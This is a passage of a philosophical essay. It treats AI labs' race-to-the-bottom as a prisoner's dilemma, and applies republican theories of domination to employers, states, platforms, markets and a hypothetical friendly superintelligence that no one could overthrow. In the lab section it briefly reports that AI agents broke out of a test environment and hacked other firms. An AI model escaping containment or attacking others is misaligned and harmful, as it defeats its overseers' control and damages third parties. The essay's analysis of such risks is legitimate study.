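4. Once everyone has copied it, nobody is ahead any more, and the thing they valued has gone.

In the smallest version, two firms, A and B, sell the same product, and each can either keep its safety department or cut it. The table gives their yearly profits in millions of dollars, after any accident costs.

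| | B keeps safety | B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps safety** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 3, B earns 13 |
| **A cuts safety** | A earns 13, B earns 3 | A earns 5, B earns 5 |

If B keeps its safety department, A earns 13 by cutting and 10 by keeping. If B cuts, A earns 5 by cutting and 3 by keeping. So A does better by cutting, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both cut and earn 5, although both would have earned 10 if neither had cut. This is the prisoner's dilemma. The managers can end up in it even though both understand the table, and neither has to be malicious.

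In this example, accidents hurt the firms themselves. If the harm fell entirely on people living nearby, both firms might profit most if both cut safety. The neighbours would then want a safety law, but the firms would have no reason to ask for one.

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply to Alexander, argues that he is too pessimistic because he seems to assume that people are completely selfish. It suggests that 95% selfish is closer to the truth. If that means A values a dollar of B's profit at five cents, that isn't enough to stop A from cutting its safety department in this example. When B keeps its department, cutting gains A 3 and costs B 7, so A would hold back only if it valued B's dollar at more than 43 cents. Five cents would be enough if the gain from cutting were much smaller, such as 0.3, and B still lost 7.

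### Ways out of the trap

A binding rule changes the payoffs. In the table, the most a firm can gain by cutting its safety department is 3, so a fine of more than 3 that is sure to be imposed would make both firms keep theirs. If inspectors catch only half the offenders, the fine has to be more than 6. Neither firm needs to trust the other, but both have to expect inspections. Alexander warns that governments face the same problem, since politicians compete for votes and donations.

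Repeated play can have the same effect without a government. The podcast Clearer Thinking describes Moloch as a prisoner's dilemma in which the players meet only once. Suppose instead that A and B meet every year, and that each firm keeps its safety department until the other cuts, then cuts its own for ever. Let *d* be how much a firm values next year's profit compared with this year's. Keeping safety is worth 10/(1 − *d*) in total. Cutting is worth 13 now and 5 in every later year, or 13 + 5*d*/(1 − *d*). Keeping safety is at least as good as cutting when *d* is 3/8 or more, and an ordinary firm's *d* would easily be that high.

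That result depends on how much a firm earns by cutting safety while the other keeps it. If that payoff were 30 instead of 13, *d* would have to be at least 0.8. If the winner could put its rival out of business for good, the rival could not retaliate in later years. Each firm must also be able to see what the other is doing, or retaliation will come too late or hit a firm that has done nothing wrong.

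The number of players also matters. Alexander's example is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, and a filter costs its owner $300 a month. If nobody filters, every farm loses $1,000 a month, so they would all gain if everyone bought a filter. But a farmer who buys one saves himself only $1. If only three farms produced the same total waste, each farm's waste would cost every farm about $333, including the farm it came from, and all three owners would buy filters without being told to. With four farms the figure is $250, which is less than a filter costs, so the owners would again have no reason to buy one on their own.

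### AI developers ask for limits

Employees of several companies building the most advanced AI describe their companies as caught in such a trap. In an open letter published on 28 July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", they said that AI companies could be close to automating AI research and that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing this work deliberately, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

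*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (thezvi, 2026) reprints the letter and reports 1,224 signatures. Willison (2026) recorded 1,324 a few days later. In an early count, the signers made up about 10% of Anthropic's staff but only 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. They were disproportionately senior, however, and included the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientist of OpenAI.

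Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explicitly compared the labs' situation to the two-firm game. Geoff Penington, a signer from OpenAI, mentioned antitrust law as a further obstacle. Antitrust laws exist partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, so the companies might be unable to make a pact even if they trusted one another completely.

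Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in November. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" and outlines a law with five elements. Three of them, risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies, would let others see whether a developer had cut corners. The other two would control the pace, including a "speed limit" on AI that builds its own successors. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports that this means waiting 60 to 90 days before a new model helps develop the next one, and that the government could block training or releases. In the game, the first three measures provide the inspectors and the other two provide the penalty.

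Amodei also argues that competition can push companies towards safety. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He is describing his own company's influence and gives no figures. This pressure plausibly reduces the gain from cutting corners, but he is also asking for a law, so he evidently doesn't think it is enough.

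Companies can show some restraint alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company paused its own training after its AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked other firms, according to Axios. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, reports that Anthropic already runs a 14-day version of the speed limit. The gap between 14 days for a firm acting alone and 60 to 90 days for everyone is what we would expect from the two-firm example, although Anthropic could also be starting small.

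A national law would not end the same competition between countries. Amodei rejects a general pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The letter asked for an international effort because countries, like the rulers Hobbes compared to gladiators, have no inspector over them.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gets the rules meant to restrain it to work in its favour. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made this charge against Amodei's plan. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks had already told the companies in September to slow down without asking for anything in return. Some supporters of regulation share the worry. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation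 is needed, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

Critics can draw a good argument from the two-firm example. Two firms in a price war face the same table of payoffs, with "cut prices" in place of "cut safety". Both would earn more if someone forced them to stop, but their customers would pay more. Competitors all wanting a binding rule is therefore no evidence that the rule is good for anyone else. Having fewer competitors makes both restraint and overcharging easier.

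Compliance costs alone can reduce the number of developers. If audits cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it on audits, while one with $100 million spends 20%. The large company might welcome the audits for that reason, even if its executives sincerely fear what they are building.

Sacks's suggestion that the companies should just slow down is weaker, because it ignores the reason they give for not doing so. He also proposes using product liability instead of official approval to discipline AI developers. Liability works like the fine in the example, except that it comes after the harm. It could work well for ordinary defects, but a company worth $100 billion that causes $1 trillion of damage can pay at most a tenth of it, so the threat of being sued would be far too weak to prevent the worst accidents.

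The charge therefore has to be judged rule by rule. It is strongest against expensive audits that apply to every developer, and exempting small companies would largely answer it. It is harder to argue that the waiting period favors the leaders, since the company with the strongest model loses the most by not using it. But if companies far behind the frontier had to wait just as long after each new model, they would find it harder to catch up with the present leaders.

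## What makes a superior power a master

A surgeon has more power than the patient on the operating table, but nobody calls the surgeon a master. AI companies, and the governments that may regulate them, have far more power than the people who live with their decisions. Writers who say that corporations have enslaved us, or that AI will, need a way to distinguish a master from someone who merely has more power.

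### Interference, exploitation, dependence and domination

People use "enslaving" to describe at least four relationships. Suppose Ana sells fruit from the only stall in town, which she rents from Ben. She depends on him because she can't earn a living without the stall. He interferes with her if he locks it when she wants to trade, and he exploits her if he doubles the rent because he knows she has nowhere else to go. He dominates her if he could do these things whenever he liked without having to answer to anyone, even if he is kind and never does them.

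If a secure lease and a working court protect Ana, she still depends on Ben, but he doesn't dominate her. If he instead lends her the stall for free and can take it back whenever he likes, he dominates her without exploiting her. Similarly, a superintelligence might have no use for human labour, and so no reason to exploit anyone, but it could still dominate everyone.

*Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) counts it as interference to remove one of a person's options, replace it with a different one, misrepresent it, or credibly threaten to do any of these. Lying and manipulation can therefore interfere with a person as much as imprisonment can.

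### Pettit's test for a master

Pettit belongs to the republican tradition, which goes back to ancient Rome and holds that to be free is to have no master. His book *Republicanism* (1997) gives three conditions for one agent to dominate another:

1. The agent is able to interfere with the other.
2. It can do so arbitrarily.
3. The interference would affect choices that the other is in a position to make.

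A power is arbitrary in this sense if its holder can use it without having to consider the interests and opinions of the people it affects. Ben may have excellent reasons for what he does with the stall, but his power is still arbitrary if he is free to act without them.

Interference that a person controls does not make the interferer that person's master. In *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, Simpson (2017) describes someone who wants to drink less and gives a friend the key to the drinks cabinet, with instructions to return it only at 24 hours' notice. If the friend refuses to hand it over that night, the friend is interfering, but on terms the drinker set.

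The standard example of domination without interference is a slave whose kindly master never stops him from doing what he likes. If freedom were just the absence of interference, the slave would be free for as long as this lasted. Republicans reply that he acts only by permission, even if he always gets it, and that he has every reason to keep the master in a good mood.

Pettit demands protection only for basic liberties, such as speaking, associating with others, moving house and managing one's own affairs. By his "eyeball test", people have enough protection when they can look others in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to them because of their power to interfere. The test concerns whether people have good reason to fear or defer, not whether they do, so a timid person with secure rights passes and a defiant slave fails.

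Critics think the test counts too many people as masters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) discusses a gentle giant who could overpower anyone but minds his own business, and a carer who could throw a frail patient down the stairs but never would. One reply is that a capacity counts only if its holder can use it without serious risk of punishment. This excludes the carer, who would go to prison, but not a giant strong enough to ignore the police, and a superintelligence would be more like the giant.

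### What slavery adds

Chattel slavery involves domination and much more. The law made a person into property. In the American South, an owner could whip a woman, sell her away from her children and own any children she had later. A Virginia law of 1662 gave children their mother's status, so slavery passed down the generations. Running away did not end a person's enslavement, because the owner could call on the state to return a runaway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Dorothea Gädeke's example of a man who has just escaped from slavery and robs an elderly slaver. He has power over the slaver for a few minutes, but the law and the surrounding society still support the slaver.

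Republicans often use "slavery" more loosely, for any life at the mercy of another's will. The political theorist Melvin Rogers objects that their theory suits political slavery, in which the rulers need not deny that their subjects are fully human. Chattel slavery in America rested on a belief in black inferiority, which legal limits on owners could not have corrected by themselves. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery in Maryland, complained in London in 1846 that people in Britain called every bad thing slavery, including hard work and not having the vote. He feared that this made actual slavery seem less horrible.

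The loose usage captures what an unaccountable boss and a slave owner have in common, but it also suggests auctions and inherited bondage, which an employee who can resign does not face. "Domination" describes the common element without that suggestion, so it is the better word for the power of employers and technology companies, and probably for that of a superintelligence.

### Sparrow's argument against friendly AI

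In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that if computers got control and we were lucky, "they might decide to keep us as pets". Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that this would be a disaster however kind the owner. He is writing against the hope that researchers can make a superintelligence "friendly", meaning that it goes on caring about human interests. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets the argument out in premises, which come to this:

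1. People should want to be free.
2. If so, they should not want anything to dominate them.
3. Anything that can interfere arbitrarily in people's choices dominates them.
4. A friendly superintelligence could interfere arbitrarily in people's choices.
5. So people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

The first three premises rely on Pettit's theory of freedom. The fourth needs the most defence, because friendliness looks like a restraint on what the machine would do.

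Sparrow argues that a friendly AI would still be a dictator, even if it interfered only when this was good for people. He sees some merit in an AI that asks people what they want and then carries it out, as a civil service is supposed to, but thinks that being willing to listen is not enough. Citizens who remain unconvinced by their government can resist it and, in the last resort, overthrow it, but nobody could overthrow a superintelligence. The paper's best point is that people who work on friendliness already believe this. They worry about the AI's goals because they doubt that anyone could stop it.

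The hardest case for Sparrow is a machine with a guarantee that it will never want to harm anyone. He admits that this pushes republican intuitions to their limits. But he thinks people are still subject to the machine's whims if it could harm them if it wanted to. They would be free only if its design made it impossible for it to want to harm them. He doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence, and wonders whether a machine that had them would be an agent. Fixed motives would also be dangerous if the machine's makers had misunderstood people's interests.

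Sparrow concludes that if superintelligence is a real risk, we should reconsider whether to do AI research at all. The five steps above don't establish this on their own, because freedom is not the only thing that matters. He concedes that we might sometimes be right to agree to become an AI's pets, perhaps if somebody else were about to build an unfriendly superintelligence.

He also suggests why researchers have paid so little attention to the problem. They tend to assume that freedom is only non-interference, and he suspects that this assumption suits the organisations that fund them, which already have vast power over the users of their products. His examples include the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which received money from the foundation of PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel, and the Future of Life Institute, which a co-inventor of Skype helped to found and Elon Musk helped to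 fund. These connections don't show that the researchers are wrong, but Sparrow is right that anyone who accepts his standard has to apply it to the funders too.

### The same argument against God

Luck replaces "a friendly superintelligence" with "God" and asks whether the argument still works. He borrows the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. Such a being would be perfectly good too, because it would know what was best and nothing would divert it from acting accordingly. But it could still interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could overthrow it or look it in the eye as an equal. If the argument is sound, people should hope that God does not exist. Anyone who would welcome a good God, including an atheist who would like to be wrong, has to reject one of the premises.

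Luck rejects the first premise as it stands. He thinks people should want to be *optimally* free, meaning as free as possible while leaving room for something to dominate them for the right reasons. He imagines two futures in which a friendly superintelligence helps people transform themselves. In both, they grow decadent and decide to attack any alien civilisation that might threaten their luxury. In the first, the AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the second, the AI can act against those interests, and it stops the attacks. The second future is better, even though its people have a master. Luck also cites Anca Gheaus's argument that parents should have some power to dominate their children, because removing it entirely would deprive children of the care and intimacy they need.

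The story of the aliens shows that something should stop people from committing genocide, which republicans never denied. They accept police and courts, which stop crimes and also answer to the public. Luck needs a case in which no accountable power would be enough, and he gets one by making all of humanity guilty. Parents are also a poor model for permanent rule, since children grow up. Luck accepts that children are vulnerable in ways that adults are not, and uses the example of parents only to show that domination is sometimes permissible.

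So Luck has to give up the claim that people should want freedom without exception. Sparrow can keep all his premises if he accepts that the existence of a perfectly good God would be bad for us, at least as far as freedom goes. Otherwise, he has to weaken a premise or find a relevant difference between God and the machine. It doesn't help Sparrow that Swinburne's God cannot want to do wrong. Sparrow allows that people could stay free under an AI that could not act against their interests, but a perfectly good being could act against people's interests whenever that was right, as the AI in the second future does.

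A more practical difference is that developers have to decide whether to build a superintelligence without being sure how it will turn out, while nobody has to decide whether to build God. Luck says he is not particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of master. His reply is therefore a stronger objection to the principle that domination is always bad than to the warning about AI.

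### Employers

The same test applies to institutions that already exist. It asks who could interfere with someone's basic liberties, and what could stop them.

In *Private Government*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2017) compares the typical American workplace to a government that gives almost everyone a superior to obey. In her analogy, orders can change without notice, the subjects can't vote their rulers out, and the government owns all the productive property and plans the economy from the top. The chief executive corresponds to a dictator, and being fired corresponds to exile. She calls this private government because the people in charge can give orders, punish disobedience, and treat their reasons as none of their subjects' business.

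Some employers' power has extended well beyond working hours. In the early twentieth century, Ford sent inspectors to workers' homes unannounced, and workers had to keep a clean house and not drink to qualify for the five-dollar daily wage. According to Anderson, only about half of American workers today have even partial protection for what they say off duty, and many of the others could lose their jobs over a Facebook post.

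Laws against discrimination stop some abuses, and so do unions where they exist. Workers can also resign, and a firm can't imprison them for it. Anderson thinks the freedom to resign is a weak check because most workers would have to move to another employer with the same powers. *Talking About Private Government*, a review of economists' rebuttals, summarises her as saying that only a small minority can realistically leave.

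How much this matters depends on the worker. According to the political theorist Frank Lovett in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who can easily find an equally good job depends very little on the present one. A software engineer with several offers can probably face the manager without fear, but an immigrant whose visa depends on the job may not be able to. A law against unfair dismissal would help the immigrant even if it didn't change the manager's character.

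### States

A state interferes with everyone by taxing them, making laws for them and imprisoning some of them, and in practice nobody can avoid living under one. Pettit argues that it still need not dominate its citizens if they jointly control how it uses its power. A constitution can protect their right to leave, and independent courts can make officials treat like cases alike. Elections, protests and lawsuits can limit which laws a government imposes.

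He adds a "tough-luck test" for people on the losing side. Suppose the government decides to build a prison behind someone's house. The system passes if this person has good reason to think the decision was just bad luck, because the proper procedure would have produced it even if no official had borne them ill will.

A dictatorship plainly fails, but some democracies may fail part of their population too. A minority that loses every important vote for decades has reason to suspect that its losses aren't just bad luck. Pettit offers his sketch only to show that a state without domination is a coherent idea, and he leaves open how feasible it would be to design one.

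### Technology platforms

*Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) applies the test to companies such as Facebook, TikTok, X and Google. The people who could interfere are mostly executives, since they decide what their algorithms promote or hide. Governments can also interfere through these executives. Before an important Turkish election, X's owner, Elon Musk, complied with demands from the country's leaders to censor some posts, and the people of Turkey had no authority over his decision.

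Users can leave, but Hamilton thinks this protects them very little. To avoid Google's data collection, a person would have to disconnect almost entirely from the internet. Those who leave still live under the politicians whom other users help to elect. He thinks users get more protection from tools such as Apple's option to ask apps not to track them, and from the European Union's Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act. These laws restrict how companies gather data and require them to police content.

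Some of Hamilton's examples are less convincing than others. In one, a man shops for an engagement ring in a private browser so that targeted advertisements won't spoil the surprise. This is a nuisance, but hardly a threat to a basic liberty. Hamilton also acknowledges research that has eased some fears about algorithms radicalising people, and replies that their *potential* to influence society is enough. But that potential depends partly on how far a news feed can change people's beliefs, so the research does count against him. The case is stronger for power over who can speak and who hears them, which the Turkish episode shows directly.

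The checks on employers, states and platforms are often weak, but people can strengthen them. Sparrow, by contrast, assumes that no check on a superintelligence would work. That assumption doesn't fit today's AI systems, which their developers can still retrain or switch off. For now, the worry is mostly about the power of the companies that run these systems.

### Whether anyone could be free by this standard

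Simpson argues that nobody could ever meet Pettit's standard. In his example, the slave has three masters, any two of whom could overpower him together, though none could do it alone. If one master is hostile and the other two are kind, the slave clearly depends on those two staying kind. Simpson thinks the slave is still unfree if all three are kind, because he would be in danger if just two of them turned hostile.

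His more realistic example is a Dalit, a member of the group once called "untouchable", who draws water from a village well that upper-caste people also use. Within living memory, villagers lynched Dalits for this. Suppose everyone in the village has sincerely rejected the caste system. They could still attack him together if they changed their minds, and by Pettit's standard, other people's good intentions do not make a person free.

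Simpson turns this into a dilemma about government:

1. A state dominates its citizens unless they have the power to resist it.
2. No citizen can resist a modern state alone, so they must be able to do it together.
3. People who can act together against a state can also act together against any one person.
4. So either the state dominates each citizen or the other citizens do.

He concludes that freedom always depends partly on other people's civic virtue, their willingness to restrain themselves.

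Pettit rejects the third step because acting together takes coordination as well as numbers. A constitution gives citizens ready-made plans for checking their government, such as voting and going to court, and each can expect the others to play their parts. But it gives them no plan for persecuting a neighbour. Similarly, drivers avoid collisions together by following the rules of the road, but those rules don't enable them to attack cyclists together. Hostile racists in a café, however, do dominate a customer they despise if each knows that the others would back him up.

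This is a good answer to the charge that domination is everywhere. But it makes the Dalit's freedom depend on what his neighbours expect of one another, and those expectations could change if their convictions changed. So even on Pettit's account, freedom seems to require some of Simpson's civic virtue.

If Simpson is right that people can be free while relying on someone else's goodwill, Sparrow's third premise is false. A friendly superintelligence might then be no more of a master than a decent neighbour is. But if some people in a village turn violent, others of about the same strength can resist them, whereas nobody could resist a superintelligence that changed its mind.

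### Power or inferiority

The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks republicans have misidentified what is wrong with having a master. According to Pettit, Kolodny argues in his 2023 book that the wrong is subordination, which means ranking beneath another person. Kolodny objects that the domination standard is based on what might happen instead of how people actually treat one another. He also thinks this standard makes domination inescapable, since other people could always join forces against anyone.

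Pettit answers that Kolodny conflates two kinds of possibility. A boss who can sack a worker at will has that power today, whether or not the boss ever uses it. The worker's neighbours might form a gang next year, but until they do, no gang has power over anyone. The boss therefore dominates the worker now, whereas the gang is only a risk, and how much it should worry the worker depends on how likely it is.

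He also argues that Kolodny's ideal gives the law too small a role. On Kolodny's account, greater power becomes subordination only if the stronger party uses or welcomes it, or the weaker one submits. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, Torvald has legal power over his wife, Nora. If he were entirely well-meaning and regretted having this power, he would no longer be subordinating her on this account. But the law would be the same and he could change his mind tomorrow, so Nora would surely still have something to complain about.

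Kolodny's view does better with another case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that of two equally skilled gunslingers in a place without law. Each could kill the other at any moment, so each seems to dominate the other by Pettit's conditions. Yet it is odd to call both masters when neither ranks above the other.

Kolodny's standard, however, has a serious drawback for comparing institutions with AI. He holds that only individual human beings can be someone's superior, and that ranking a person below a collective body is a kind of category mistake. On this view, a company could not subordinate its workers, although its executives could. Presumably a superintelligence could not subordinate anyone either, even if it ran their whole lives. Pettit's standard covers any agent with a will, so it can apply to both a company and a machine, but not to a market, which has no will.

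## Whether a market can dominate anyone

Many people who say that we are "already enslaved" are complaining about the economy rather than a particular boss or company. Their claim can be true only if there can be domination without a master. Pettit's account rules this out, but other political philosophers think it is possible.

Two cases help test the answers. In the first, Marta packs boxes in a warehouse. She can resign whenever she likes, and several nearby firms would hire her, but she has no savings and has to work for somebody. In the second, a government wins an election on a promise to raise corporate taxes. Hundreds of investors, each acting alone, signal that they will move their money to a neighbouring country. The government expects a recession and drops the policy.

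The second case, from Jaarte's *Capital Flight and Domination by Diffuse Collectives* (forthcoming in *Politics, Philosophy & Economics*), has real counterparts. For example, François Mitterrand's government came to power in France in 1981 and later reversed many of the economic policies it had promised, and Jaarte gives capital flight a central role in the reversal.

### Pettit's defence of markets

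Pettit wrote in *Republicanism* that a dominating party "cannot just be a system or network or whatever". Bryan (2022) explains in *Structural Domination and Freedom in the Labor Market* that Pettit wants to distinguish protecting people against chance and scarcity from protecting them against what other people may try to do to them. That distinction would be lost if unintended obstacles counted as interference.

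On this view, competition protects Marta. If an employer mistreats her, she will leave for another firm, and no single employer sets the going wage. The political theorist Robert Taylor, who shares this view, wants governments to make this protection work through antitrust laws and a grant of capital to every citizen, so that workers can afford to leave a bad employer or start their own firm.

Pettit accepts that the way a society organises its economy and laws usually explains why some people have power over others. If Marta's town had only one warehouse and no other work, the lack of competition would explain how the owner could dominate her, but her master would still be the owner rather than the local labour market.

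In the tax case, no single investor is rich enough to sway the government. The investors are not a group agent, since they have no procedure for making joint decisions. They are not even a team in the republican sense, which requires each member to know that the others want to act together. An investor who expects a panic would rather sell before the others do. If the investors formed a cartel and threatened the government, Pettit could call it domination. Without a cartel, the government faces a large economic loss, much as it would if the harvest failed, but nobody dominates it.

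### A worker with many possible masters

The political theorist Alex Gourevitch rejects this picture of the labour market. He draws on the "labor republicans" of the nineteenth-century United States, who said that workers "assent but they do not consent" to the wage contract. As Bryan presents it, his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A minority of people own the land, machinery and other assets that production requires.
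2. People without such assets cannot support themselves independently. They cannot steal or rely on charity, and although some of them can become owners, not all of them can.
3. So they have no reasonable alternative to selling their labour to one owner or another.
4. They are therefore subject to the owners as a group, even if each of them can leave any particular owner.

Gourevitch thinks this involves an indirect kind of intention. It is enough that the owners defend the unequal distribution of property that leaves Marta without an alternative, even if they don't know she exists.

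The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another reason to look beyond individual employers. Suppose Marta is between jobs. She has no employer, but she can't refuse to work for one. No particular employer can be the source of this constraint, because she hasn't met her next one yet.

The argument depends on what makes an alternative "reasonable". Bryan takes a definition from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who counts an alternative as unacceptable if it is both worse than the option a person takes and particularly bad in itself. Serena Olsaretti suggests that giving up a basic need is always unacceptable. By either standard, Marta has to work even if she enjoys packing boxes, while a lottery winner who packs boxes for pleasure does not have to.

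Arnold (2017), in *Capitalism, Class Conflict, and Domination*, imagines a sceptic who asks whether someone with several job options, a decent wage and reasonable conditions can be a "wage slave". Having more job offers doesn't answer Gourevitch, since they all come from employers. But it limits what any one employer can get away with, which is most of what Pettit cares about. A job offer also gives Marta a new option. An employer who pays her badly because she is desperate may be exploiting her without having caused her desperation.

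Bryan responds by looking for dependence instead of interference. He points out that a worker can have a reasonable alternative to employment and still depend on people with much more capital. Suppose a basic income lets Marta leave the warehouse and write apps. She will then need Apple and Google to accept her apps on their terms. Cities can be in the same position. In 2017, 238 cities in the United States competed for Amazon's second headquarters, and their bids included tax incentives, an exclusive airport lounge and an offer to rename streets.

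Bryan therefore adds a second test. It measures how far people rely on others' cooperation or permission to meet their needs through productive work, and how far they can make those others take their interests into account when deciding whether to cooperate and on what terms. Reliance without enough control is dependence, which he counts as domination. A small basic income would not end this dependence. Some trials pay about $6,000 a year, which might cover an American household's groceries but not its rent.

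As it stands, this test seems to count too many relationships as domination. A baker relies on customers who are free to buy their bread elsewhere without considering her interests, yet it would be strange to call them her masters. Bryan accepts that regulation can protect small traders adequately in ordinary markets, but no regulation makes people buy bread. The difference between the baker's customers and Amazon must be partly how unequal the two sides are in each relationship.

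### Wrongs that no one person commits

Lillian Cicerchia, another philosopher of the labour market, took a position between Pettit and his critics in 2022. She agrees with the critics that Pettit's principle misses domination that nobody intends. But she thinks an account that leaves out agents will fail to explain how this domination persists. In her view, the way firms organise work gives people reasons to build structures on purpose, and these structures have dominating effects that nobody intended. People's social positions in turn shape their intentions.

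Suppose Marta's manager buys software that times every worker's movements, because a rival has cut its costs that way. Other warehouses do the same. Each manager intended only to keep up, but changing jobs no longer frees Marta from being timed. Cicerchia's approach explains this better than talk of "the market", because it identifies the decisions behind the result and the reasons for them. It also suggests where to intervene, since a law could change those reasons for every manager at once.

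Vrousalis (2021), in *The Capitalist Cage*, is more concerned with who is responsible. He argues that the wrongs of structural domination cannot be fully divided among the individuals and groups involved. In his example, Adam and Eve live alone on an island, and Eve falls into a pit. Adam could rescue her without losing anything, but will do so only if she agrees to do all the housework forever, which is domination between two people. Now suppose a third party, the Regulator, pushes women, and only women, into pits. Adam makes the same offer, but it is now part of a system of sexist domination.

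According to Vrousalis, structural domination always has at least three parties: the powerful, the vulnerable, and something that regulates the relation between them. Under capitalism the first two are capital and labour, and he thinks the state is a plausible regulator. Marta is in the pit, employers offer her a way out on their terms, and the state enforces the property rights that keep her from climbing out alone. Her employer might be a decent person who pays the going rate, and anything that employer has done wrong would not fully explain her complaint.

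Anca Gheaus, replying to Vrousalis's summary of his article, asked whether the regulator has to be a separate agent. Adam and Eve might both believe that women should do the housework. If a shared belief can be the regulator, the theory covers many more cases, but we can no longer use it to decide whom to hold responsible for the pits.

The tax case is also awkward for Vrousalis, because the state is the one giving way. He could answthat the same state protects the investors' right to move their money. But then the state is an odd sort of regulator, because the arrangement it upholds also harms it.

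### Domination by people who never coordinate

Jaarte argues that investors can dominate a country's citizens even though no single agent does. The argument starts with an example in which Alice and Andy own chemical plants on opposite banks of a river, upstream from a fisherman called Bart. Waste from one plant would do no harm, but waste from both would combine into a poison that kills the fish. Without consulting each other, Alice and Andy each tell Bart that they will dump their waste unless he pays $1,000 a month for its disposal. He has no legal remedy, so he pays one of them.

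Neither owner can ruin Bart alone, so by Pettit's definition neither dominates him. But a single company that owned both plants would dominate him. Jaarte asks what difference single ownership could make to Bart, who faces the same choices and has to keep powerful people happy either way.

Separate ownership of the plants could make some difference. Suppose fishing earns Bart $3,000 a month. A company that owned both plants could demand nearly all of it. Two separate owners who wanted his business would undercut each other until the fee was close to the $1,000 that disposal costs, because he needs only one of them to stop. Competition therefore protects Bart from extortion, as Pettit would expect, but he still has to pay one of the owners, which is Jaarte's complaint.

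Jaarte calls Alice and Andy a "diffuse collective". Such a collective dominates someone when all of these conditions hold:

- Its members share a disposition to act in a certain way, because each has reason to do so given their own aims and beliefs.
- The public can recognise what they do as one kind of behaviour, such as pollution or capital flight. This leaves out people with only a minor part in it, such as the plants' customers.
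- Their combined behaviour, or the expectation of it, changes what the victim can rationally do and affects basic liberties.
- The victim cannot make enough of them take the victim's interests into account, and has no similar power over them.

The last condition rules out domination between the baker and her customers, since they usually have about the same power over one another. It also means people in a complex economy do not dominate each other just by depending on one another.

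Capital flight meets the conditions if the investors own enough of the economy. When capital leaves, people lose their jobs and the tax revenue that pays for welfare shrinks. Jaarte compares this to a landlord who threatens to evict a tenant unless she votes for his candidate. The investors' power over jobs gives them power over tax policy, just as the landlord's power over the tenant's home gives him power over her vote. Workers can also leave the country, strike or boycott companies, but moving a family is much harder than moving money. Ownership is also very unequal, with the richest tenth of Americans holding 93% of stock market wealth.

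This theory gives up part of what made Pettit's distinctive. For Pettit, a slave owner dominates even if he never interferes, but in this theory a diffuse collective dominates only if its members are disposed to act in the harmful way. Jaarte accepts this to avoid Simpson's objection that almost any crowd could turn on someone. So if enough investors became patriotic and stopped caring about taxes, the domination would end at once, without any change in the law.

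Competition creates a harder problem. Even if the investors stay and pay the higher tax, foreign rivals with lower taxes can sell better and cheaper products, and they drive the domestic firms out of business. The recession comes anyway, so the investors' threat to leave seems to make no difference to what the government can do.

Jaarte's best reply is that investors can move money very quickly, while firms can struggle on against foreign rivals for years, giving a government time to adjust. But Jaarte also claims that investors would still dominate even if the two recessions were equally severe and came at the same moment. A murderer is still a murderer if someone else would have killed the victim a second later. This analogy shows that the investors caused the recession, but not that they dominated anyone. If every one of them had to leave or go bankrupt, they had little more choice than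 the government did.

In Jaarte's account, the dominators are people, and he does not claim that the market itself dominates anyone. He thinks citizens may escape the particular harm of domination when competition limits everyone's freedom equally. Governments could reduce the dominators' power by restricting movements of capital or agreeing on common tax rules with their neighbours.

### Whether anyone can argue with a price

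*Slavery with extra steps* (2024), an article in *Contemporary Political Theory*, goes further and argues that markets can dominate people impersonally. It finds that slavery and market relations involve the same harm, which it calls the "logic of domination", but that a different kind of relation produces the harm in each case. The article extends Pettit's own idea of discursive control to explain how a market could produce this harm.

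Discursive control is, roughly, the ability to reason with others and have them give weight to what one says. A slave lacks it because the owner never has to answer the slave's reasons. Marta can argue with her manager about her pay, but the manager may sincerely agree that she deserves more and reply that the firm would lose its contracts if it paid more than its rivals. She then has nobody further up to argue with.

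According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the political theorist William Clare Roberts finds a similar thought in Marx, that market forces subject people's practical reasoning to the need for profit, regardless of what they think is worth making. A producer can challenge a rival by selling something better or cheaper, but this only keeps the market going.

The tax case fits less well. Ministers talk to investors and may persuade some that the tax is sensible. But an investor who agrees with the minister may still sell for fear that others will.

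This view captures the frustration in both cases better than Pettit's does. But owners can't argue with a price either, as the Staffordshire potters found when they asked Parliament to restrict child labour. If having no one to argue with is enough for domination, then the market dominates Marta's employer too. Marta's position is worse because she has much less to fall back on, but that is a difference in wealth rather than domination.

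### The weather objection

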